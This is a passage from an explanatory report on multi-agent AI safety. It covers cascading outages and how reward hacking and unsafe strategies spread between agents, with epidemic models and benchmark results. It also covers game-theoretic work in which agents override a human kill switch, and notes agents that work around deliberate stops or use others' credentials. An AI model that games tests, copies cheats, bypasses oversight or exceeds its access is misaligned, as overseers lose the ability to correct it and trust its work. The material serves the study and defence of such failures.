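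After 02:25, the queue and the failover were keeping the failure going, so the useful interventions were at those two points. Both interventions reduced what the system was doing, whereas more of the normal recovery work would only have lengthened the queue.

The outage also made some means of control unavailable. For about an hour and a half, many customers could not sign in to the console they use to manage their services. Until 02:40 they could not open support cases, and AWS had to repair some internal tools before it could proceed with its own recovery. A company that relied on that console to shut down its agents might not have been able to stop them.

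### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

A brief pause was far more effective in the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when US share and futures prices fell steeply within minutes and then recovered much of the loss. The crash centred on the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 share index. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, a trade-press account of the official findings, reports that a fund manager's automatic program sold about 35,000 E-mini contracts between 14:32 and 14:45. Long-term investors as a group sold about 80,000 and bought only about 50,000. Trading programs reacted to one another as well as to news. The official report, as quoted in WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, warns that such interaction "can quickly erode liquidity", meaning the supply of willing buyers and sellers.

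At 14:45:28 an automatic safeguard at CME, the exchange where the E-mini trades, paused trading in the contract for five seconds. Selling pressure eased, buyers returned, and prices stabilised and began to rise. Slides the SEC (2010) published that May also date the rebound from the pause. FIA's *Special Report CFTC and SEC Hold First Meeting Joint Advisory Committee* reports that the gap between buying and selling prices quickly returned to normal.

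The fund manager's program kept selling until 14:51, while the market was rising. CME had helped end the fall without stopping that program or knowing who was running it. It could do so because every E-mini order had to pass through the exchange, much as every refund in the shop needs the payment key.

The evidence for the pause is mainly its timing, and nobody can say what prices would have done without it. The pause also covered only one market. FOW dates a second liquidity crisis, in individual shares, to about 14:45, when the futures market was about to recover. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that members of an official advisory committee thought the pause had worked well but doubted that five seconds would be enough if major news broke. A pause gives traders time to reconsider a fall caused by their own reactions, but if prices are falling for a good reason, they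 will probably fall again when trading resumes.

### From servers to AI agents

Some of these lessons apply directly to agents built on language models, although none of the cases involved such agents. Agents reach databases and payment services through the same kinds of requests as other programs, so their retries multiply in the same way. An agent can also add its own layer of retries. If it calls a failing tool ten times, and the tool sits above three layers that each make four attempts, the database may receive 640 requests. The number of calls the agent makes depends on the model's judgement unless the software around the model limits it.

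AI agents are more likely than ordinary programs to pass on a plausible wrong answer. Reid and colleagues warn of cascading reliability failures, in which one agent's mistakes spread through a network and other agents reinforce them. Their guidance describes possible failures but does not measure how often they occur.

The AWS outage is a documented example from conventional software. AWS's support site was supposed to bypass the system holding account data if that system failed. Instead, the system returned invalid responses, and the support site acted on them by locking out legitimate customers. Timeouts and retries don't prevent this kind of failure because they only protect against missing responses.

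If ten agents work in a chain, each makes a mistake in 5% of cases, and none catches another's mistakes, about 40% of the results will contain at least one mistake. Real chains may do better because later agents sometimes notice mistakes, or worse if one mistake leads to others.

Checks that look independent can fail together if they rely on a single model. Suppose three agents must all approve a refund and each misses 5% of frauds. If their misses are independent, all three miss only one fraud in 8,000. If they run on the same model and miss exactly the same frauds, all three miss one in 20. Reid and colleagues call this shared vulnerability "monoculture collapse". Telukunta, Lilis and Baron (2026), in *The CASE Framework*, also list it as a risk, and classify 82% of the documented agent failures they examined as involving more than one level, such as a single agent, a group of agents, or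 the people supervising them. That figure does not measure how often a shared model causes agents to fail together, and it comes from public web reports, which are likely to favour unusual and complicated failures.

There is stronger evidence that failures cascade through shared services. During the AWS outage, customers in every region lost one way of signing in to Redshift, a data-analysis service, because a defect made that sign-in method depend on a system in Northern Virginia. Similarly, a company whose agents, guardrails and incident-response tools all use one hosted model could lose them all at once if that model failed. The shared model is also a control point, because one intervention there can reach every agent that uses it.

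The least familiar risk is that agents improvise around an outage. A conventional program that loses a service repeats the request or reports an error. An agent can look for another way to finish its task, perhaps with a different tool or someone else's credential. The owner may want this if a database is down for repairs, but it creates new connections while the system is running, which adds to the system's interactive complexity. The agent may also treat a deliberate stop as an outage and work around it.

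In the OpenAI incident, some agents worked around the repairs to the package store, while others decided to wait after Hugging Face cut off their access. Most of the agents ran on a model trained for persistence, so ordinary agents may behave differently. Staff who disable a tool can tell the agent that they did so on purpose, but given the ControlBench results, relying on that notice alone would be unwise.

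## How unsafe behaviour spreads between agents

Behavioural contagion is the spread of a way of acting from one agent to others through messages, files or example. When staff find an agent breaking a rule, removing it solves the problem only if no other agent has picked up the behaviour. Unlike an overload cascade, contagion can happen while every component is running normally, with no outage to alert anyone.

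Suppose the shop now runs twenty research agents, and a guardrail lets a refund through only if the case file contains the words "delivery record checked". One agent starts writing those words without checking anything. Other agents read old case files to see how to word their own notes, and some of them also begin writing the words without checking. Shutting down the first agent doesn't remove its notes from shared memory or stop the agents that copied it.

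### A simple model of contagion

An agent originates an unsafe strategy if it comes up with the strategy itself, and adopts one if it acts on a strategy from another agent. It passes the strategy on when its output exposes other agents to it, which can happen unintentionally, for example through a file in a shared folder. It recovers when it stops using the strategy, either because it corrects itself or because someone resets or isolates it. An ordinary safety test gives one agent a clean task, so it measures only how often agents originate unsafe strategies.

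Wu and colleagues, who audited test software for hidden connections, also built an epidemic model from these events. In its simplest form, an affected agent reaches c others an hour, each of them adopts the strategy with probability q, and affected agents recover at a rate of r per hour. An agent then stays affected for 1/r hours on average, and in that time it converts an average of

R = cq/r

other agents. If R is below 1, outbreaks die out. If R is above 1, they can grow until the strategy runs out of new agents to reach.

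With c = 5, q = 0.4 and r = 1, R is 2. One affected agent leads to two more on average, those two lead to four, and the tenth step adds 1,024. If recovery is equally likely at any moment, the average number of affected agents grows 2.7-fold every hour, reaching about 150 after five hours. After one hour an average of 2.7 agents are affected, so staff who remove the first agent at that point remove at most one of them.

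Chance matters a great deal at the start, because the first agent may recover before it converts any others. With these numbers, half of all outbreaks die out on their own. If q were 0.1, R would be 0.5, and outbreaks would affect two agents on average, including the first.

A strategy that agents rarely originate can still cause trouble. Suppose it arises in one run in 10,000. A company that tests the agent 1,000 times has a 90% chance of never seeing it. Over 20,000 runs, however, the chance that it arises at least once is

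1 − (1 − 0.0001)²⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.86

The chance that at least one outbreak of the unsafe strategy starts is 86%. Half of outbreaks die out, so the chance that at least one takes off is about 63%. Training that made the strategy ten times rarer would lower the 86% to 18%, but would not make an outbreak smaller once it had started.

Real networks of agents break most of the model's assumptions:

- **The runs are independent.** Agents that share a model and a prompt may go wrong together. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson, a strategist at the Cooperative AI Foundation, points out that something in a shared environment, such as a code repository, could mislead many agents at once. Staff might take this for contagion and look for a source that does not exist.
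- **Every agent has similar contacts.** An agent that writes to a shared file may reach hundreds of others at once, as agents did on the message board of July 2026.
- **Each contact is with a new agent.** In a small team, agents keep meeting the same colleagues, so an outbreak slows sooner than the model predicts.
- **The chance of adoption is fixed.** In experiments it varies with the model, the task and the number of examples an agent has seen.
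- **Exposure ends when the agent recovers.** A file can go on influencing readers long after its author has stopped, until someone deletes it.

Wu and colleagues say that R has to be estimated for each deployment rather than taken from a benchmark. The formula is more useful for comparing remedies than for predicting how many agents an outbreak will reach.

### Agents that inherit unsafe work

To measure adoption, Wu and colleagues built RogueHandoff-20, a set of 20 simulated jobs in areas such as software releases, refunds and medical communication. In each job the agent has four tools. Two look up facts, one carries out a prohibited action, and one resolves the case safely. A model with weakened safeguards worked on each job until it was about to take the prohibited action. The researchers then gave another model the unfinished record, presented as its own earlier work, and told it to continue.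 They used a protected log to count only the prohibited actions that this second model carried out.

The researchers also gave each model a legitimate version of the job and, separately, a direct request to take the harmful action. The table shows how often four models carried out the prohibited action.

| Model | Normal task | Direct harmful request | Inherited unsafe work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0% | 90% | 95% |
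| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 5% | 40% | 85% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0% | 10% | 40% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0% | 20% | 55% |

Qwen3.8-27B did almost anything it was asked, so inheriting the work made little difference. The other three models were much more likely to finish a harmful job that seemed to be under way than to start one on request. A company that tests only direct requests would therefore underestimate q.

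The results also depended on how much of the record the model inherited. When DeepSeek V4 Flash received only part of it, it never carried out the prohibited action, but it never resolved a case safely either. It ran out of time or left the job unfinished. The absence of harm is therefore poor evidence that a model has recovered.

The benchmark is small, with one run per job in each condition. A model that causes no harm in 20 normal tasks could still have a true harm rate of up to about 14%, so the first column does not show that unsafe strategies are rare. The unsafe work was also artificial, and no agent passed it on to a third agent. Wu and colleagues state that their results do not show how often such behaviour arises naturally or that agents can sustain a cascade by themselves.

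### Cheating by example

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied agents that could see one another's work. Reward hacking means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Vaid ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, about 80% of them based on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would fail. Vaid instructed the agents not to write code just to pass the tests, and to report any task they could not complete.

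Only 7% of agents working alone cheated. In teams with a shared record of past submissions, 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was empty and they had nobody to copy. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When that sentence was given to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated, and when it was removed from the team instructions, only 4 of 68 team agents did. In this case, editing the instructions reduced initial cheating, whereas replacing an agent with another copy would have left the cause in place.

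When the record showed that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% of agents cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Other OpenAI models were also susceptible. With one accepted cheat in the record, GPT-4.1 cheated in 86% of cases, up from 9%, and GPT-5.6 Terra in 58%, up from 17%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

Catching cheats did not fully stop them from spreading. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the code still cheated. Vaid's explanation is that an "accepted" label acts as permission, but agents can still learn a working method from rejected code. Vaid did not test whether deleting rejected code from the record would stop the copying.

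Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the latest code of six neighbours. Vaid programmed one agent in each network to cheat in every round and 64 to submit honest work. On one problem, the share of the remaining agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds. Of those with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. On a second problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated, although their networks also contained an agent programmed to cheat. Whether a strategy spreads evidently depends on the task as well as on the agents and their connections.

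These experiments are strong evidence that agents copy one another, because Vaid changed one feature at a time. They are weaker evidence of how often cheating would start and spread at a company, because in most of them Vaid supplied the first cheat and honest work could never pass.

### When the source has gone

In Vaid's networks, the original cheater stayed throughout. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, tested what happens when it leaves. They trained small models with rewards for passing automated tests until the models learned to cheat, then showed the models' passing code to agents without this training. Those agents' passing code became the examples for the next agents, and so on along a chain, so the original cheater was involved only in the first step.

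Across the full set of tasks, honest solutions gradually replaced the cheats, but on hard tasks cheating persisted in several chains. With Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, one kind of cheat became more common along the chain as code comments justifying it became more frequent and more persuasive. This is direct evidence that removing the source of unsafe behaviour may not be enough to stop it.

Hu and colleagues derive their own version of R, which applies while cheats are still rare:

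R = kθ/u

Here k is the number of earlier submissions an agent sees, θ is the chance that it adopts the cheat if exactly one of them contains it, and u is the chance that its code passes if none of them contains the cheat. Suppose k is 5 and θ is 0.1. If agents can solve only a quarter of the tasks, R is 2 and cheating spreads. If they can solve 80%, R is about 0.6 and it dies out. Giving agents tasks they can solve is therefore a safeguard in itself. The July incident fits this pattern, since most of the tasks discussed on the message board had never been solved by any model.

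The models' susceptibility differed from what Vaid's results might suggest. Claude Opus 4.7 copied one source's cheats in 52% to 85% of attempts, depending on how many examples it saw, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in fewer than 1%. But in one setting, GPT-5.5 cheated in about 29% of cases when it retried a failed task with the error report. A company therefore cannot safely apply a value of q from one experiment to a different model or way of working.

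Cheating can also bring an agent into contact with more agents. After seeing the cheating agent's record of passing tests, several of the orchestrators that Hu and colleagues tested gave it more tasks than they gave an honest version of the same agent. The orchestrators did not cheat themselves, but where agents share their code, giving the cheating agent more tasks exposes more agents to the cheat.

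*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) studied ideas and goals that lead the agents adopting them to pass them on, and concluded that the risk is real but currently limited. Harmful ideas spread less well than harmless ones, and agents with work to do often got distracted and forgot to pass anything on. Ideas also spread poorly through an intermediate agent to the rest of a team. If each contact passes an idea on with probability p, the idea needs more than about 1/p contacts per affected agent to keep growing, which is the same threshold as R = 1. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, the researchers found several attempts to spread ideas but no very successful one.

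The attack on Hugging Face shows how hard it is to measure how unsafe behaviour spreads outside an experiment. Anderson reports that one agent cited its peers' involvement as a reason to continue. However, agents were unlikely to find the message board unless they were already looking for a way to cheat, so the board may have attracted agents inclined to misbehave as well as influencing them. Anderson concludes that it is not yet clear how strongly the behaviour spreads.

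### Herding without an offender

A group of agents can also go wrong when no agent has broken a rule. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) adapts the Music Lab, an experiment in which people chose among unfamiliar songs. The researchers created 48 new songs and tested 168,480 agents across 13 models. Each agent saw the titles, picked four songs, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend.

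For each model, one group of agents chose independently. Eight groups saw how many recommendations each song had received so far, and eight more saw the songs ranked by those totals. By a standard measure of distance between distributions, seeing only the totals moved the models' choices about nine times as far from their independent choices as it had moved people's, and seeing a ranked list moved them about four times as far. In all 13 models, the choices of the first 30 agents in a ranked group predicted later popularity better than the songs' independent appeal did.

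The human groups tended to correct themselves. In 15 of the 16, later choices were closer to the independent ranking than earlier ones. The models' choices did not move consistently in either direction, and with ranked lists the average change was close to zero. This does not rule out correction over a longer period.

The comparison with people is rough. The human participants listened to music, chose how many songs to try and downloaded the ones they liked, while the agents read lyrics and had to pick exactly four. Hashemi and colleagues say a matched human experiment is needed. The comparison among models is more reliable because they all did the same task. Models designed to reason before answering were much less prone to herding, and when lists were ranked, GPT-5 came close to the human result.

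Removing the agents that chose first would not undo their influence, because their recommendations would still be in the totals. Someone would have to reset or hide the totals. A company that lets agents see which supplier or answer earlier agents preferred could end up with a bad collective choice that can't be attributed to any one agent.

### Why teams fail to correct problems

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) found that teams of agents often did worse than single agents, even though a team should in principle recover faster because it has more chances to notice a mistake. In the main task, agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. Meeting both requirements was impossible.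 The researchers compared one agent with a team of a manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model.

With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for programs written by teams of agents than for programs written by single agents. The gap was 36 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and 5 points or less for the two least capable of the five models. But on a second task, writing a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. A model's behaviour alone, or in a team on another task, is therefore a poor guide to how it will behave in a team on a new task.

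The main explanation seems to be diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Teams were less likely to test the whole program, to notice that it harmed patients, and to try to fix the harm once they had noticed. These three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the 24-point gap in the sepsis task, averaged over the five models, but explained the gap in the news task less well. An AI model labelled the behaviours from records of the runs, so the 84% figure is suggestive and does not prove the cause. The teams also failed to correct a problem, which does not show that unsafe behaviour passed from agent to agent.

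Several obvious fixes were unreliable, including a group chat, mutual review, and telling every programmer that it was personally responsible for safety. Having the manager name one programmer as safety lead, with authority to change any file, worked better. The most reliable arrangement combined a safety lead with a written safety specification from the manager. It brought teams close to single agents on nearly every model, though with Opus 4.6 they remained 8 points behind on the news task. The researchers tested only Claude models.

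In the simple model, a safety lead can raise r without making any agent better at recognising a problem. The shop's agents might all notice that nobody is checking delivery records, but the records will stay unchecked if each agent treats the problem as another agent's job.

### Fewer contacts, more resistance or faster recovery

If R is 2, halving the contacts, halving the chance of adoption or doubling the rate of recovery would each lower it to 1, below which outbreaks die out. These changes reduce R equally, but their drawbacks are very different.

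| Change | Needed to bring R from 2 to 1 | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer contacts | c from 5 to 2.5 an hour | Agents lose useful help, honest examples and warnings |
| More resistance | q from 0.4 to 0.2 | Agents reject some good work and spend time checking the rest |
| Faster recovery | Average time affected from 60 to 30 minutes | Resets discard useful context, and false alarms interrupt honest agents |

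Cutting contacts between agents is the most dependable measure because it does not rely on an agent's judgement, but it also loses some of the benefit of using a team. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations Are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*, found across 12 tasks that teams achieved business goals better than single agents but behaved less well. Contacts also let agents correct one another. When the honest agents in Vaid's networks posted warnings, cheating stood at 12% after three rounds, compared with 30% when they stayed silent. It makes sense to start by cutting contacts that serve no purpose. The shop's research agents, for example, do not need to read one another's old notes to check a delivery.

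In tests by Papadopoulos and colleagues, a brief warning in an agent's instructions about ideas that spread themselves made it almost completely immune to them. Such a warning may do less against ordinary bad practice, since some of Vaid's agents cheated even though all had instructions not to. The timing of a warning also matters. After a teammate's warning, 20% of agents copied a cheat that had no label, but 82% copied one that the record already showed as accepted. Hu and colleagues tested separate agents that check finished work. These blocked most cheats, but even the strictest also rejected some genuine solutions.

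Resetting an affected agent is a quick way to make it recover. In Vaid's experiments, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on their next problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figure was 39%. Most of the influence was therefore in the conversation. A reset removed it, but also removed whatever the agent had learned about its job. Resetting an agent also leaves shared files unchanged, so the new agent may pick up the same habit from them. Other agents can sometimes help an affected agent recover. In several of the tests by Papadopoulos and colleagues, an agent with a warning persuaded an affected one to rewrite its own instructions.

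Small changes in all three can be enough. With four contacts an hour, a 30% chance of adoption and an average recovery time of 48 minutes, R falls from 2 to 0.96. Each of these changes is less drastic than halving the contacts, but an R so close to 1 leaves little margin for error and would still allow some sizeable outbreaks.

Anderson warns that pressure to withstand exploitation by other agents may tie an agent more closely to its current goal and make it less corrigible. An agent trained to ignore another agent's bad advice may therefore be slower to accept a legitimate instruction to stop.

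## Whether agents that accept shutdown alone accept it together

An agent can change how another agent responds to a stop without passing on a habit or an argument. Each agent's expectation that the other will keep going despite the stop may be enough. Safety tests usually examine agents' cooperation one agent at a time, so they can miss this effect where a stop relies on that cooperation.

Game theorists study this question with a simple model called the off-switch game. In the version with several agents, those that would each wait for a person's approval when alone may all act without it when together. The game describes what an agent would do if it correctly calculated the best way to reach its goal. Only experiments can show whether AI models behave that way.

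### One agent with an off switch

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models an agent that works for a person and is considering an action. The agent can act at once, bypassing the person's off switch. It can wait, telling the person its plan and letting the person approve it or switch the agent off. Or it can switch itself off. The action is worth u to the person, which may be negative, and switching off is worth zero. The agent wants whatever is best for the person but does not know u. It has only a belief about u, meaning a probability for each possible value.

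Suppose the shop's payments agent has prepared a batch of refunds. The agent estimates that the batch has an 80% chance of being worth £100 to the shop and a 20% chance of costing it £100, so acting at once is worth £60 on average. If the agent waits for an employee who never makes a mistake to check the batch, the shop gains £100 when the batch is good and loses nothing when it is bad, so waiting is worth £80 on average. Because an infallible person's decision is never worse than the agent's, the agent never gains by disabling the switch, even if it is almost certain that the action is good.

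Real employees make mistakes. If this one judges wrongly with probability m, waiting is worth 80 − 100m pounds, which falls to £60, the value of acting at once, when m reaches 0.2. The agent should wait only if the employee is wrong less than one time in five, which is how often the agent would be wrong if it acted at once. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and should not offer the toddler an off switch.

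In the usual version of the game, people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. The person approves an action worth u with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−u/β))

The number β measures how erratic the person is. If β is close to zero, the person is almost always right, and if it is very large, the person might as well toss a coin. Suppose the agent's belief about u follows a Gaussian distribution, the familiar bell curve, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, prove that the agent waits exactly when

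|μ| ≤ σ²/2β

An agent waits if its uncertainty (σ) is large enough relative to how far the action's expected value is from zero and how erratic the person is (β). When σ and β both equal 1, the agent waits if the expected value is between −0.5 and 0.5. For example, it waits at 0.4, acts at 0.6, and switches itself off at −0.6.

The proof starts from the advantage of waiting over acting, which is the average of −u/(1 + e^(u/β)) when μ is positive. This expression has a factor e^(−u/2β), and multiplying a bell curve by that factor moves its centre down by σ²/2β. The rest of the expression takes equal and opposite values at u and −u, so it averages to zero when the shifted curve is centred on zero, which happens at μ = σ²/2β. If μ is smaller, more of the shifted curve lies below zero and waiting is better than acting. The case of negative μ follows by symmetry.

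The formula suggests making agents less sure of themselves, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that an agent with more uncertainty than the evidence warrants is less useful, and that the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from. They also assume that the agent can learn about u only from the person's decision. An agent with another source of information might do better to disable the switch, find out more, and then decide for itself.

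### Two agents and one marketing manager

Agrawal and colleagues extend the game to several agents that choose at the same time. They call an agent individually corrigible if, when every other agent is off and it faces the one-agent game, waiting is at least as good for it as acting or switching itself off.

Their definition for a group uses a Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices in which no agent could do better by changing only its own choice. An equilibrium is pure if no agent chooses at random. A group is corrigible if "everyone waits" is an equilibrium and if, in every pure equilibrium, each agent finds waiting at least as good as its other options.

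Their main example is a firm with two advertising campaigns. Each of two agents controls one campaign, and one marketing manager oversees both. An agent can launch its campaign directly, overriding the manager's kill switch, or ask the manager, or scrap the campaign for good. If only one campaign runs, the firm earns that campaign's profit, u₁ or u₂. If both run, they share the budget 40/60, and the firm earns

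0.4u₁ + 0.6u₂

Each agent is optimistic about its own campaign, with a mean of 0.48, and pessimistic about the other's, with a mean of −0.48. All the standard deviations and β are 1. The table gives the profit each agent expects the firm to make, with agent 1's estimate first. Both agents care about the same profit, but their estimates differ because their beliefs differ.

| | Agent 2 acts | Agent 2 waits | Agent 2 switches off |
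|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 acts | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| Agent 1 waits | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| Agent 1 switches off | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

Each agent is corrigible on its own. When agent 2 is off, agent 1's expected payoff is 0.49 from waiting, 0.48 from acting and 0 from switching off, so it waits. Agent 2 also waits when agent 1 is off.

Suppose both agents plan to wait, with agent 1 expecting 0.39 and agent 2 expecting 0.40. Agent 1 can raise its estimate to 0.41 by acting instead. Agent 2 then expects 0.10 from acting but only 0.03 from waiting, so it acts too. Agent 1 keeps acting, because waiting would lower its estimate from −0.10 to −0.18. Both agents acting is therefore the only pure equilibrium, although by their own estimates both would do better if both waited.

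Neither agent objects to oversight itself. If agent 1 waits, the manager may decide to run only campaign 2, which agent 1 expects to lose money. Agent 1 prevents this by launching campaign 1. Agent 2 reasons the same way about campaign 1 and launches campaign 2, so the manager has nothing left to decide. Willingness to wait is therefore not compositional, meaning that two agents that would each wait alone may not wait together. Similarly, an operator with one budget dial could not steer a pair of agents, even though each could be steered separately.

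### Separate payoffs and shared ones

Agents that are individually corrigible remain so together if their payoffs add, so that the result of both acting is u₁ + u₂. A manager with two requests is then in effect making two independent decisions. In the approval formula, e^((u₁+u₂)/β) is the product of e^(u₁/β) and e^(u₂/β), so neither decision affects the probability of the other.

Whatever agent 2 does then adds the same amount to all three of agent 1's options. That amount is the expected value of u₂ if agent 2 acts, the value of letting the manager decide about u₂ if it waits, and zero if it switches off. This cannot change which option is best, so if agent 1 would wait when alone, it waits whatever agent 2 does. The same argument applies to agent 2 and to any number of agents, and it does not require bell-shaped beliefs. If each agent strictly prefers waiting when alone, everyone waiting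 is the only pure equilibrium.

For payoffs that do not add up, Agrawal and colleagues derive a test that they call the marginal contribution principle. Let f be the payoff when both agents act. If agent 2 acts, agent 1's marginal contribution is

z = f(u₁, u₂) − u₂

When agent 2 acts, agent 1 is willing to wait exactly when z passes the one-agent test. Agent 1 must now consider how much difference its action makes, given what agent 2 is doing, rather than how good the action is.

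A small bonus for acting together can lead an agent to act when it would have waited alone. Suppose the joint payoff is u₁ + u₂ + 0.15, perhaps because two advertisements reinforce each other. An agent that expects 0.4 from its own action would wait if it were alone, because 0.4 is below the limit of 0.5. If the other agent acts, the first agent's expected contribution rises to 0.4 + 0.15 = 0.55, so it acts too.

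In the advertising example, agent 1's contribution is 0.4(u₁ − u₂), with a mean of 0.384, down from the 0.48 it expects from its campaign alone. Its uncertainty falls proportionally much more, because splitting the budget dampens both gains and losses. The variance drops from 1 to 0.32, which lowers the limit from 0.5 to 0.16, well below the mean of 0.384.

Whether a company should worry therefore depends on how its agents' work interacts. The payoffs nearly add up when agents refund different customers, but not when one agent refunds a customer and another sends the same customer a replacement kettle, since either would settle the complaint and the shop would lose money by providing both. They also don't add up when two agents edit the same program or spend from the same budget. Agrawal and colleagues report finding incorrigible groups with many kinds of joint payoff, and consider the additive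 case the exception.

### What the result depends on

The assumption that matters most in practice is that "act" overrides the switch. If the firm's advertising account accepts a campaign only with the manager's approval, neither agent can launch one directly. This removes the first row and first column of the table, so each agent can only wait or switch itself off, and both wait whatever the other does. The danger is therefore for companies that rely on an agent's willingness to ask for approval instead of enforcing that step.

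The manager in the example is also very unreliable. With β equal to 1, the manager approves a campaign that would lose a full unit, a typical loss here, 27% of the time. If β falls below 0.625, where that error rate is about 17%, agent 2 prefers to wait even when agent 1 acts, so both acting is no longer an equilibrium. A manager who never made mistakes would remove the problem for any joint payoff, because giving them more options can never make the outcome worse.

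However, the result doesn't depend on the agents being so close to the limit of 0.5. With the same manager, it is an equilibrium for both agents to act whenever each expects a gain of between 0.3 and 0.5 from its own campaign and an equal loss from the other's. Over part of this range, it is also an equilibrium for both to wait, so the outcome depends on what each agent expects the other to do.

The agents in the model choose once, simultaneously and without communicating. Real agents often act in turn, and in the table the outcome then depends on who goes first. If agent 1 goes first and commits itself to waiting, agent 2's best reply is to wait, and the manager keeps control. If agent 2 goes first, it does best by acting, and agent 1 then acts too. A promise to wait would not help, because agent 1 would gain by breaking it.

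Better communication with the person isn't a sure remedy either. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, study one agent and one perfectly rational person who have different information. In their example, a person wants to delete some files with the help of an AI assistant. Only the person knows whether the computer runs an old or a new operating system, and only the assistant knows which system the deletion code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely:

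| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | +3 | −5 |
| New system | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits and cannot say which code it has, the person's best policy is to approve only on the new system, which gives an average payoff of 1. If the assistant runs old code without asking and waits only when it has new code, the average rises to 1.75. An agent that wants the best for the person will therefore sometimes act without asking, even if the person makes no mistakes. If the assistant could tell the person everything it had seen, it could safely leave every decision to the person. But Garber and colleagues prove that a limited communication channel can make an agent defer less often than it would with no channel.

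In the advertising game, neither agent changes its beliefs, although each knows exactly what the other believes. A sensible agent might treat the other's optimism about a campaign as evidence for that campaign. If the two agents averaged their views, both would expect zero from either campaign, and both would wait. Agents with different information or training may not reach such close agreement.

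The agents override the manager without any conflict of interest, so the assumption that they all want the same thing makes the result more worrying, even if it seems unrealistic. Agents that work for different companies also have conflicts, and Agrawal and colleagues expect such settings to be harder. Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop (2025), in *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games*, studied two agents that are unsure what kind of game they are in. It may be one where each agent has a best choice regardless of what the other does, or one like rock-paper-scissors, where the best choice depends entirely on what the other does. For some beliefs, an agent became more willing to accept supervision as the person became less rational, which a designer would be unlikely to expect.

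Agrawal and colleagues' definition of corrigibility is stricter than a company needs in order to stop its agents. It counts a group as incorrigible if an agent would rather switch itself off than wait, and this is true of some of the incorrigible cases they plot. An agent that scraps a campaign without asking may cost the company money, but it doesn't prevent the company from shutting anything down.

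### Learning from other agents' interruptions

The off-switch game leaves out learning. An agent that learns from experience can come to avoid interruptions because they lower its rewards, and with several agents it can also learn from interruptions of the others. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with two self-driving cars on a narrow road, Adam's in front and Bob's behind. Each car is rewarded for arriving quickly and penalized for getting too close to the car ahead.

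Adam, in the front car, sometimes takes over and brakes, which slows both cars, but he doesn't brake when Bob's car is very close behind, for fear of a collision. Bob's car therefore learns to follow too closely, because the small penalty for this is less than what it would lose from the delays. Adam's brake still works, but he is afraid to use it with Bob's car so close, even when there is snow on the road. A learning method designed to make a single agent safe to interrupt would not prevent this if each car used it separately.

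El Mhamdi and colleagues set two conditions for a group of learning agents to be safely interruptible. The agents must keep trying every action in every situation, however often people interrupt them. What an agent learns from a step may depend on the situation and on every agent's actions, but not on how likely people were to interrupt.

The conditions hold if every agent can see what all the others did, keeps exploring enough, and uses a suitable learning rule. One such rule is Q-learning, in which an agent keeps a running estimate of the long-term reward from each action. Bob's car could then record that Adam's braking slowed it down, rather than attribute the delay to its own driving. In this setting the property is compositional, meaning the whole system has it if each agent does.

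The guarantee fails for agents that see only their own actions. El Mhamdi and colleagues prove this with two agents that each earn a reward of 1 when they choose the same option, A or B, and nothing otherwise. Interruptions force the first agent to choose A and the second to choose B. The more often people interrupt the second agent, the less often the first is rewarded for choosing A. The first agent cannot see why, so it lowers its estimate of A. The remedy is to tell every agent when any agent has been interrupted and have all of them discard what they observed in that step.

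These proofs cover agents that store their estimates in a table and can see the complete state of a small, finite world. El Mhamdi and colleagues left neural networks to later work, so the guarantee does not extend to agents built on language models. A company that trains such agents on records of their work might still apply the idea by leaving out the runs in which someone stopped an agent. But if staff mostly intervene after seeing that something has gone wrong, discarding those runs would hide the bad outcomes, and the agents would learn that such mistakes are rarer than they are. The proofs avoid this problem by assuming that interruptions depend on the situation and the actions, not on the outcome.

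### Agents that create other agents

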